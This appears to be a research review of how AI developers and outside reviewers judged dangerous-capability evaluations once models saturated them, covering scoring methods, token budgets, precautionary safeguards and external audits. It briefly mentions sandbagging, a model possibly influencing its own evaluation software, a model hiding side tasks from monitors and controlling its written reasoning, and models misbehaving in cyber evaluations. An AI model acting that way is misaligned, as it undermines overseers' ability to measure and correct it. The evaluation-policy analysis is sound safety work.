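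First-try scoring also weakens any claim of inability, because a model that fails once might succeed if an attacker tried again. Failures under best-of-many scoring are stronger evidence. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta allowed its model ten tries at each of 40 Cybench puzzles and it solved only 10, so the 30 failures are more convincing than first-try failures would be. If a developer switched to first-try scoring to get its model back under a rule-out bar, the evidence would change but the risk would stay the same.

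*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that even the best-of-many score is not an upper limit on what a model could do after further training. The gap between the two scores comes from solutions the model can already produce but doesn't produce reliably, and someone with access to the model might train it to produce them more often.

### Cost and time

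When two models pass every task, one may still use far less time, tokens or money. On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third of GPT-6 Astra's time. But such differences can have little to do with ability. Dong and colleagues compared six systems that tied on Terminal-Bench and found a sevenfold difference in the tokens a typical run used. Among the four with comparable prices, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, and the cheapest system used the model with the highest price per token. The researchers concluded that cost mostly reflects prices and wordiness, and recommended reporting it separately from quality.

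Another way to separate models is to count solutions that exceed a token budget as failures. AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks makes it possible to rank models again, but failing under the cap is weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability. Even the ranking is becoming less informative, because Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of these tasks with the cap in place.

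The size of the token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, AISI found that time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens per attempt, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget. AISI and Irregular had already found that models released since November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than standard ones.

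AISI recorded the fewest tokens that any model needed for each of 78 hacking puzzles and 211 software tasks, and compared this with the time people take. It found that human time is a useful guide to the minimum token budget, although the variation is large and the minimum may fall as models improve. A developer could use this relationship to check whether a model's budget was large enough for its failure to help rule out a capability. If a model fails a ten-hour task on a budget that has never been enough for tasks of that length, the failure is not evidence of inability.

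A few thresholds include cost in their wording, among them Google's and Anthropic's highest thresholds for AI research. A model that could do a research team's work only at fifty times the team's cost would fall below Google's. Its developer could truthfully claim that the model can't do what the threshold describes, but the claim might not stay true, because prices fall and models become more efficient.

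### Consistency across repeats and variants

Another way to make an easy test harder is to require success on every one of several tries. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service tasks, made this idea prominent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the result that GPT-4o solved 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try but succeeded in all eight tries on only 25 percent. If every task had been equally hard and the tries independent, it would have succeeded in all eight on about 2 percent. The model was reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, which the single-try average doesn't show.

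Ranking models by consistency can change their order. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 tries at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 solved the most tasks at least once, 94 percent, but solved only 18 percent on all 20 tries. Claude Opus 5 solved the most on all 20 tries, 48 percent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on first tries and second on tasks solved every time.

Google researchers applied this approach to questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try. They reached 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across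 repeated tries and variants.

Measuring consistency recovers much of the ability to rank models, since the top five were within 2 points of each other on single tries but ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 percent on consistency. Some of the gap comes from how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the results would probably overstate inconsistency on ordinary easy questions. Because 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, the test may also rank models mainly on that skill.

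Inconsistency is poor evidence of inability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat reliability as separate from capability, because a highly capable system can be unreliable. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. The best models in the Google study could evidently answer the questions, because they scored 100 percent when allowed more than one chance. If those questions had been steps in a weapons project, the developer could not have used the 86 percent score to argue that the models lacked the skills.

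Consistency matters in projects that allow no second chances, where small error rates compound over many steps. In those projects, a consistency score can reveal a weakness that isn't visible in a nearly perfect average. An attacker on a closely watched network or a laboratory with a single sample of some rare material might have only one chance. Most projects let people check and repeat steps, which mostly removes the weakness. To base an inability claim on inconsistency, a developer would therefore have to show that the model's user could neither notice its mistakes nor recover from them.

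## How developers changed their decisions, tests and policies

Developers had to decide whether to release each new model, even when the old tests could no longer support a decision. From 2025 onwards, they added safeguards when they only suspected a model was dangerous, replaced tests, rewrote policies, and based arguments on a model's behaviour or its similarity to an older model.

### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

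In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3, a package of filters against weapons-related requests and stronger security against theft. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out that a model had crossed the matching capability threshold, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. It hadn't concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it called the step precautionary and provisional.

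OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. It rated the system High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex High in cyber on similar grounds. It carried both ratings over to its next general-purpose model a month later, in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

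A precautionary rating that turns out to be wrong does less harm than underestimating a dangerous model. If the model is weaker than the developer feared, the developer has spent money unnecessarily and inconvenienced some biologists. The rating also protects the developer from misleading results in its own tests. In June 2026 Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology exercise, below the bar of 0.80 and Claude Mythos Preview's score of 0.81. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped steps the marking scheme rewards. Because Anthropic already treated such models as past its lower biology threshold, the low score had no effect on the safeguards.

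Rating models on suspicion makes the rating less informative. OpenAI gave the same label, High, to ChatGPT agent on suspicion and to later models on much stronger evidence. Developers also have less reason to keep the underlying tests informative. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was focusing on tests for the higher biology threshold because new frontier models get the lower threshold's protections by default.

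Precaution is also much harder at the next level up. When OpenAI could no longer rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra in August 2026, it paused some of the work on the model. Anthropic took a partial precaution with Mythos 5. It judged the model to be near but below its higher biology threshold, and still added filters that keep ordinary users away from frontier biology research, with a separate programme for vetted researchers. Filters can't stop a state from getting at the unfiltered model, for instance by stealing it, and Anthropic conceded that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of doing so if it made a determined attempt.

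Developers don't always take precautions when a test result is uncertain. In September 2026, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without refusal training ran influence campaigns in a test and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both are fair reasons to distrust a high score, but Anthropic had added safeguards in response to similar uncertainty in biology.

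Google's alert thresholds are a less demanding form of caution. Reaching one commits the company to examine the model more closely but doesn't settle how dangerous it is. Their weakness is that an alert is informative only the first time. Gemini 2.5 models set off the cyber alert in 2025, and any stronger successor will presumably set it off too, so in practice the alert has become a standing requirement to run harder tests.

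### Dropping tests that models had passed

For Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic left out every biology test that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated. It also removed a set of questions about creative biology, because expert red teaming had superseded them, and a set of short computational biology tasks, because it had found possible faults in their instructions and scoring.

Anthropic said that these tests had played only a very limited role. But two months earlier, it had judged its automated tests for the higher threshold, including both of the removed tests, largely saturated. If the scoring was faulty, Claude Opus 4.6's pass on all six computational tasks may have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

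Dropping a saturated test saves staff time and keeps high scores from making an assessment look more thorough than it was. But readers can no longer compare scores on that test from one model to the next, and the developer loses a simple way to notice poor elicitation or sandbagging, which can cause a sudden drop in scores on an easy test. Anthropic seems to have been undecided. It stopped reporting its AI research tasks for Claude Opus 4.8 in May, reported them again for Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, and had stopped running them by September.

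The tasks still helped to compare models while they were back in use. On the task of speeding up the training of a small language model, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 both reached about 70 times the original speed. Anthropic then made a harder version that started from code someone had already optimised, and this separated the two models, with Opus 5 reaching 14.2 times the starting speed and Mythos 5 reaching 8.4 times.

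A test can also have plenty of headroom and still deserve retirement. One example is SecureBio's test of designing viral DNA that gets past gene-synthesis screening. Out of ten target viruses, each model succeeded on this many:

| Model | Published | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 2 |
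| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 1 |

No other test puts these models in that order. Anthropic believes the grading program wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. In September Anthropic added that the program may also pass designs that would not work, and said it would retire the test.

### A harder test scored against 57 people

Anthropic needed a biology test that its models had not already passed and could not have memorised. It got one from Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to engineer gene therapies. Since 2018 Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology and had never published the data.

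The test-taker receives RNA sequences, each with a number from a laboratory measurement, and isn't told what the number means. The task is to predict the numbers for a second set of sequences and then design new sequences that would score as high as possible. People had two to three hours. Anthropic gave each model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, and ran it eight times. Dyno graded people and models by the same rules.

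The test has two thresholds. A model meets the lower one if its average run beats 75 percent of the people, and the higher one if its average run beats the best person. Mythos Preview met the lower threshold on both prediction and design, and its predictions also beat 90 percent of the people. It did not meet the higher threshold on either.

This test is better designed than most because its bars come from measured human performance, its answers can't be in the training data, and its higher bar left room above current scores. Anthropic describes the task as an early indicator, necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous sequences, so a clear failure is evidence that a model can't design them. Claude Opus 4.8 partly failed in May 2026, when it passed the lower bar on prediction but missed it on design. Anthropic concluded that the model did not match the top of the job market at designing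 sequences.

By May, Anthropic had found that its original scores no longer separated its newest models well, and added two more. One is the median quality of all the sequences a model designs. The other is how well the model ranks the top 5 percent of sequences, which are the ones a laboratory would make. The human results had not been scored this way, so the new measures can compare models with each other but not with people.

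Using an average run for the bars also favors the models' developer. A team with a laboratory could run a model eight times, make the best design from each run and keep whichever worked, so the best run would matter more to that team than the average one. One of Mythos 5's eight runs beat the best person's design.

By May 2026, Claude models had passed a second Dyno task, which was to predict which of 1,000 altered virus shells would assemble properly. The virus is harmless and is used to deliver gene therapies. To pass, a model had to outperform a public protein-prediction program by reasoning alone, and every Claude model from Opus 4.6 onwards did.

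The task became informative again because some runs let the models train on misleading public data from a related virus. Anthropic scored predictions by how often a model ranked a working shell above a failed one. Opus 4.8 did so 80 percent of the time with no data and 75 percent with a mixture that included the misleading data, while Mythos 5's score held steady. Anthropic had earlier attributed the drop in other models to poor scientific judgment, so it counted Mythos 5's steady score among its strongest evidence that the model was close to the higher biology threshold.

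OpenAI also rebuilt some of its safety tests, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests rather than what it can do. Its earlier standard tests had become fairly saturated, so it wrote new ones around cases that its existing models handled badly. Tests made this way are certain to have headroom at first. But as OpenAI points out, their scores are a poor guide to ordinary use, since the questions were chosen because models got them wrong.

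### Arguing from behaviour and safeguards

A developer can also meet a threshold's requirements without settling whether its model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this for AI research. Its policy at the time required two things once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The company needed security at AI Safety Level 3, which it already had, and a written case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

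When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was more capable than Opus 4.5. It explained in February 2026 that it didn't want compliance with its policy to depend on difficult and subjective judgments about capability. It had prepared a report for Opus 4.6 and said it would publish it shortly after the launch.

This was sensible because, if the staff survey was wrong and Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, the company had already met the obligations that would follow. But the new argument needs its own evidence about whether the model has harmful goals and whether anyone would notice it acting on them. That evidence has problems too. Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such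 a role to influence the tests, though it did not think this had happened.

The argument also gets harder to make as models improve. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The company had already raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low in its August 2026 Risk Report. It did so because of incidents it had disclosed in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a test score.

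The argument that safeguards make a model safe works better for the risk that the model misbehaves than for the risk that someone steals it, because a developer can monitor its own systems but not a stolen copy. If an outsider gets the weights, the developer's safety argument again depends on what the model can do.

### A policy with fewer yes-or-no verdicts

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions required the company to decide which AI Safety Level applied to each model for each danger, so its system cards focused on whether a test showed that a model had or had not crossed a threshold. Anthropic must still say whether a model has crossed each threshold, but the cards now give those judgments less weight, and the company must also provide an overall risk assessment.

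That assessment goes into a Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's models and their safeguards. The first came out in February 2026 and the next in August. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any model that is significantly more capable than those it has analysed. If it has the matching safeguards in place, it may spend less time assessing whether the model has crossed the threshold.

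A Risk Report can include factors that no single test measures, such as monitoring, security and how many people have access. It also covers models that are not released to the public. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report included two internal models, one somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and meant only for use inside the company.

Under the old system, an outsider could compare a score with a threshold and see that the company owed a response, even if the threshold was badly placed. The new system's judgments that risk is "low" are much harder to check. Risk Reports can also lag behind new models. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, the most capable model in its latest Risk Report was Opus 4.6, so the analysis had to be pieced together from updates in system cards.

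OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 separates the internal report on what a model can do from the one on whether its safeguards are good enough. An advisory group of staff reviews both before leadership decides. Separate reports keep the conclusion about capabilities visible. They also mean that OpenAI still needs tests that can support such a conclusion, which may be part of the reason it has replaced so many.

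Anthropic also rewrote the higher biology threshold. In April 2026 it covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups create weapons far worse than past ones. Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making people more productive, but said this was not the danger it had in mind. By May the threshold required a model to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists (perhaps hundreds), compared with what a team could do using the best AI of 2023.

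Anthropic called the new wording a clarification and argued that its earlier reasoning about past models would hold under either version. That is plausible, and the new wording is easier to test, as the crop exercise showed. But the company made the change after a model had arguably met the old wording, and the change made it harder for a model to count as dangerous, as did the lower bar for critical failures in the protocol trial.

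### Judging a new model by an older one

Trials with people take weeks, and Anthropic released a major model almost every month in mid-2026. For models it thought were weaker than its best, it skipped the trials and argued that if the stronger model is below a threshold, the weaker one must be too.

| Published | Model | Human-run biology tests | Basis for placing it below the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
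| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Its own results |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | No | No stronger than Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Its own results |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | No | Weaker than Mythos 5 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes, with no control group | Its own results |

Anthropic also judged that Claude Sonnet 5, released at the end of June, did not advance the frontier set by its larger models.

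The logic is valid, and skipping the trials frees experts for the models that most need them, but it depends entirely on the comparison being right. The case for Opus 4.8 was good. Across nine general life-science tests, it beat Mythos Preview on one, tied on another and did worse on seven. It also came out ahead on two biology safety tests, DNA screening and ranking RNA sequences. Anthropic attributed the DNA screening lead to the faulty grader. The RNA lead disappeared on the new measure, where Opus 4.8 scored −0.03 and Mythos Preview 0.21 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance).

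The decision on Opus 5 was closer, because it mostly tied or beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests even though Anthropic judged it the weaker model. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the virology troubleshooting questions, against 0.56 for Mythos 5. It also had the better median RNA designs and matched or beat Mythos 5 on the virus-shell task. Mythos 5 did slightly better on most measures when both models could study earlier attempts.

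The deciding evidence came from a small experiment. Anthropic asked each model to plan and run a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. One run produced 17 unranked designs after the model gave up on distinguishing the two proteins. The other produced no designs and gave no output for its last eight hours. In both runs, the model got stuck checking its own work.

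The experiment is closer to real research than any of the automated tests, so it deserves some weight. But it included only one run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, one success for Mythos 5 and two failures for Opus 5 would happen up to 15 percent of the time. Anthropic noted that it hadn't run such experiments at scale.

Anthropic also changed which evidence it relied on most between May and July. In May, Mythos Preview, the reference model, had the better median RNA designs. In July, the new model, Opus 5, had the better ones, and Anthropic gave more weight to other evidence. Each choice is defensible on its own, but a developer that chooses which evidence to rely on after seeing the results can nearly always find some that supports the ranking it expected.

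The ranking on the virology questions was also unstable. When Anthropic updated the test's software in September, Opus 5's score fell to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose to 0.59. The correction happened to support the company's judgment, but it also showed that a lead of three or four points on this test can come from the software.

As a result of the verdict, Anthropic made Opus 5 generally available with the same biology protections as Opus 4.8, without the extra filters on frontier research that it had put on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In Anthropic's apps, requests blocked by those filters go to the most recent Opus model. If Anthropic kept to that rule after July, some of the biology questions it withheld from Fable 5 went to Opus 5, which had about the same scores on Anthropic's automated biology tests.

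### How errors could build up along a chain

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Anthropic wrongly judged the reference model to be below the threshold, and a 5 percent chance that a comparison fails to detect that a new model is stronger. After one comparison, the chance that the new model is past the threshold is at most 15 percent. If Anthropic compared each model only with the previous one, that limit would rise by 5 points per release and reach 30 percent after four, so the assurance would weaken each time. The true chance would be lower than the limit, since a model can be stronger than its reference and still fall short of the threshold.

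Comparing each model only with the previous one can also miss small gains that add up. On Anthropic's capability index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, each with an uncertainty of about four points or more, so Anthropic reasonably called them indistinguishable. If five successive releases each gained one point, no comparison between consecutive releases would detect a difference, but the fifth would be five points above the starting model. That is about four months of progress at the average pace since mid-2024.

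Anthropic has mostly avoided long chains in which each model's assessment relies on the previous model's. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were each one step from a model with its own human trials, and Anthropic stated that its AI research verdict on Mythos 5 did not rest on "a bound inherited" from an earlier model. But the reference assessments have become weaker. Mythos Preview had a virology trial with a control group, Mythos 5 had a control group only in chemistry, and Mythos 5.1 had none.

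The argument can fail because of price even when the comparison of ability is right. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz accepted the reasoning for that model on condition that being half the price and somewhat faster didn't change the answer. Price could change the answer for AI research, because Anthropic's threshold there depends partly on a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five, so a model no more able than its predecessor could cross the threshold by being cheaper.

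OpenAI mostly compares new models with earlier ones to justify keeping a cautious classification. For example, it continued to treat GPT-5.4 as High in biology because it had treated GPT-5.2 that way. Carrying over a High classification can only add protection. A developer needs much better evidence that the newer model is no more capable before carrying over a finding that the older one was below the threshold, because doing so removes scrutiny.

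Comparison with earlier models cannot set an upper limit on the capabilities of a model stronger than all of them. Anthropic said that its more capable internal model was a smaller jump from Mythos 5 than Mythos Preview had been from Opus 4.6. That limits the size of the jump, but whether the jump crosses a threshold depends on how close Mythos 5 already was, and Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 near the threshold in biology.

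## How outside reviewers judged the evidence that was left

Once component tests stopped ruling much out, people outside the companies had to decide how far to trust trials, staff surveys and comparisons with older models. Reviewers of particular claims mostly accepted that the model was below its threshold, but they thought the developer's published evidence was too weak to show it. They disagreed more about what passing a test means and what a developer should do when it can't tell whether a model is below the threshold.

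### Tests that never measured the threshold

In June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI examined the biology tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They concluded that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is very hard to interpret. This is partly because of the ceiling and partly because the questions leave out much of what makes real projects hard. AI experts disagree about how much that omission matters.

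Automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Of the three public sets the companies used most often, models had largely saturated all but SecureBio's virology questions. Ho and Berg trusted those questions most because they target practical troubleshooting skill that people rarely write down.

Ho and Berg doubted that the other two sets had ever measured danger well. In one part of LAB-Bench, a model has to find errors that the designers planted in published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. The third set, WMDP, came out of work on making models forget hazardous knowledge, and many of its questions resemble a science quiz. If they are right, developers lost less evidence than it seems when models passed these two sets. The same objection weakens the one High-level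 biology test that GPT-6 Astra still failed, since it also uses planted errors.

People who doubt that language models could help amateurs make bioweapons usually point to hands-on skill and laboratory access, two obstacles that question sets don't cover. Ho and Berg took both seriously but thought neither was decisive. Expert virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other difficulties, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. The tests therefore didn't give strong evidence that models could help an amateur build a weapon, but didn't rule it out. On that basis Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 was largely justified.

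Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND. They argued that developers create a false sense of security by counting on hands-on skill as a barrier and relying on inadequate benchmarks. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

The example shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult practical work. But Brent and McKelvey chose this single case because the man succeeded, and it doesn't show how many others failed. Making an explosive is also different work from growing a virus. In the 2025 laboratory trial, by contrast, very few novices with a language model finished the workflow. But those volunteers had much less reason to persist than someone planning an attack, so the trial doesn't refute Brent and McKelvey.

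SecureBio sees the problem as specific to biology. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* contrasts biology with hacking, where experts had long described the milestones that would make a model dangerous and could watch models reach them. Biological ability is harder to observe and measure, and the level at which it becomes dangerous is less well defined. The tests of 2026 support this view. AISI could let GPT-6 Astra attack a whole simulated network and see the result within days, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a pandemic virus.

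### Scores without a stated meaning

Stein-Perlman (2025), who tracks AI companies' safety practices, found in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the companies published strong results and then declared their models safe without connecting the two.

OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, neared the ceiling on one of four biology tests and matched or beat the experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but did not explain why they had not yet reached that point. Google published six multiple-choice biology results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. In cybersecurity, OpenAI said its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles, although its Deep Research system had solved 70 percent of them. OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion.

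Even when a developer published a threshold, it sometimes made little sense. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, participants planned how to acquire a bioweapon. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic set its threshold for serious concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet, and those people scored 25 percent. If scores stop at 100 percent, the largest possible ratio is four, so no model could have reached the threshold. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether scores could go higher. Stein-Perlman called the thresholds for this trial absurd.

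A commenter under the post defended very high bars, arguing that benchmarks don't require a model to remember things over a long project or learn on the job, so a model might have to be far better than people on a benchmark before it was much use in practice. The commenter admitted that this defence didn't fit Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to treat Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and the smaller Sonnet 4 as not dangerous, partly on the basis of such tests. If the tests are poor guides to real usefulness, they can't support that distinction.

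Stein-Perlman also gave examples in which weak elicitation had made models look further from the ceiling than they were:

- Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores weren't directly comparable.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test. When it allowed the model several attempts, the score became about 0.72.
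- Outside researchers repeated Meta's cyber tests with better methods, and on one set of them the score went from 5 to 100 percent.

Stein-Perlman picked these cases because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem was. But they suggest that some component tests looked informative in 2025 only because testers hadn't tried hard enough. Meta was probably right that its model had no dangerous hacking ability, but the tests did not support that conclusion.

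Stein-Perlman expected test results to have little effect on what companies did. That forecast no longer fully holds, since OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 over a possible Critical rating.

### Accepting the conclusion on other evidence

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was therefore very low. Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of sixteen staff. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the reasoning behind each claim separately from whether it believed the claim.

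| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |
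| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports must become more thorough | Sufficient | Yes |

METR was uncertain about the second claim because a model could speed up AI research dramatically without doing all of it, for example by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

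The survey had faults that a larger sample wouldn't fix. On the main question, the lowest answer staff could give was that the model was "unlikely" (a chance below 50 percent) to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent, or letting people write in any percentage.

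The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule the next safety level in or out, and the label on the main question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" soon. METR's own controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people can judge such effects accurately.

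METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

Months of public use are good evidence, since many people had reason to try, but this evidence comes too late to inform the release decision. Anthropic couldn't have had it in February, when it released Opus 4.6, and nobody outside a company can get it for a model the company never releases, such as the stronger internal model in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

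An outside researcher who read the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had come to a similar position. They thought the model was below all the relevant thresholds, but would have been much less sure with only the system card to go on. Their extra confidence came from METR's time-horizon estimates, guesses about tests Anthropic hadn't described, and an assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big step up from earlier models. Another reader questioned that assumption, suggesting that Opus 4.5 might have had far more reinforcement learning (training by reward on tasks with checkable answers) than earlier Opus models because Anthropic had gained the hardware to do it.

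Assuming continuity works well until a model breaks the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did five months after Opus 4.5. The same researcher also objected to the bar for the Opus 4.5 staff survey. Anthropic would have met it if a majority thought the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job and a majority put the productivity gain below threefold. Under that rule, a quarter of staff could have believed the model was past the threshold without changing the verdict. That many people who use the model every day believing this would be a good reason to doubt that it was below the threshold.

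### What private access changed

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the Risk Report, summaries of its conversations with staff and some results of its monitoring for faster progress. It also shared details of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered the material on use and mistakes meaningful further evidence that the risk was low, but not enough without outside evidence.

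Other private material weakened Anthropic's case. Only someone who had seen the survey could have noticed how its wording might influence people. The correspondence also showed a counting error. After following up with the five participants who had first given worrying answers, Anthropic wrote that none of the sixteen believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had been answering a different question and never directly answered the right one, so the correct result was fifteen people below 50 percent and one missing answer.

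One missing answer in sixteen barely affects the conclusion, but readers of the published report could not have found it. METR wrote a second version of its review on the understanding that Anthropic would correct the count. METR (2026) still directs readers to the first version in its summary of the two, because that version assesses the report as Anthropic originally presented it.

One weakness of the arrangement was Anthropic's control over publication. Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic could veto the whole review as well as redact sensitive passages. It did neither, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

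The other weakness was that METR's independent review of Opus 4.6 no longer covered Anthropic's strongest model by the time it came out. METR began work on 6 March and published on 8 May. In April, Anthropic had given a stronger model, Mythos Preview, to selected partners, and METR stated that its conclusions did not apply to that model.

SecureBio works faster because it tests models itself. It had GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters on biological content switched off. Under its published principles, it asks for versions without safety training, keeps control of the analysis and the write-up, and lets developers remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results. It also withholds some questions from all developers and compares scores on those with scores on the rest to detect models that have memorised the answers.

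Better terms do not solve the ceiling problem. GPT-5.5 scored above all the human experts on SecureBio's knowledge tests, while its results on longer tasks were strong but less conclusive. About two months later, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the next model set new records on three of four knowledge tests. A version without safety training also outperformed every earlier model on the test of getting past gene-synthesis screening. It found a method that worked against some screening systems, though SecureBio judged that a malicious person would find it inconvenient to use. So SecureBio, an independent tester, also had to rely on expert judgment about what happens outside the test to interpret a high score.

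### Three chemists and a million tokens

A group of outside reviewers responded similarly to Anthropic's September 2026 finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below its higher biology threshold. Working only from the public evidence, they agreed with the conclusion but objected that it depended on too few people. Only three experts had rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers warned that trials requiring weeks of expert time might become impractical as models improve faster, and pointed out that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since May.

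The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too small a budget on one automated test, which involved predicting and designing RNA sequences. Each run was limited to a million tokens, which cost about $50 at the price of the model's public version. The human contestants worked for two to three hours, and such specialists earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

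An inability claim concerns what a well-funded group could get from the model, and such a group is unlikely to stop at $50, so equal spending is not quite the right standard. More tokens might add nothing if the model usually finishes before it runs out. Anthropic could test this with eight runs at ten times the tokens, which would cost about $4,000. A chart of score against budget would then show whether the model had stopped improving. AISI and Irregular had already found that recent models can make good use of budgets far above the usual ones, so there is reason to expect a gain.

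The reviewers' largest concern was that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the biology verdict. Anthropic had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine its autonomy, but disclosed no similar test for chemical and biological weapons. METR's earlier review had also left out the Risk Report's two sections on these weapons. The reviewers proposed that an outside assessor should see all the private data behind such a decision and be free to publish a conclusion. SecureBio has described this approach in a report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

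Anthropic's policy moves towards this but does not require it. In version 3, the company says it will work towards comprehensive, public outside reviews of its Risk Reports, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. Mowshowitz thought it should request one next time.

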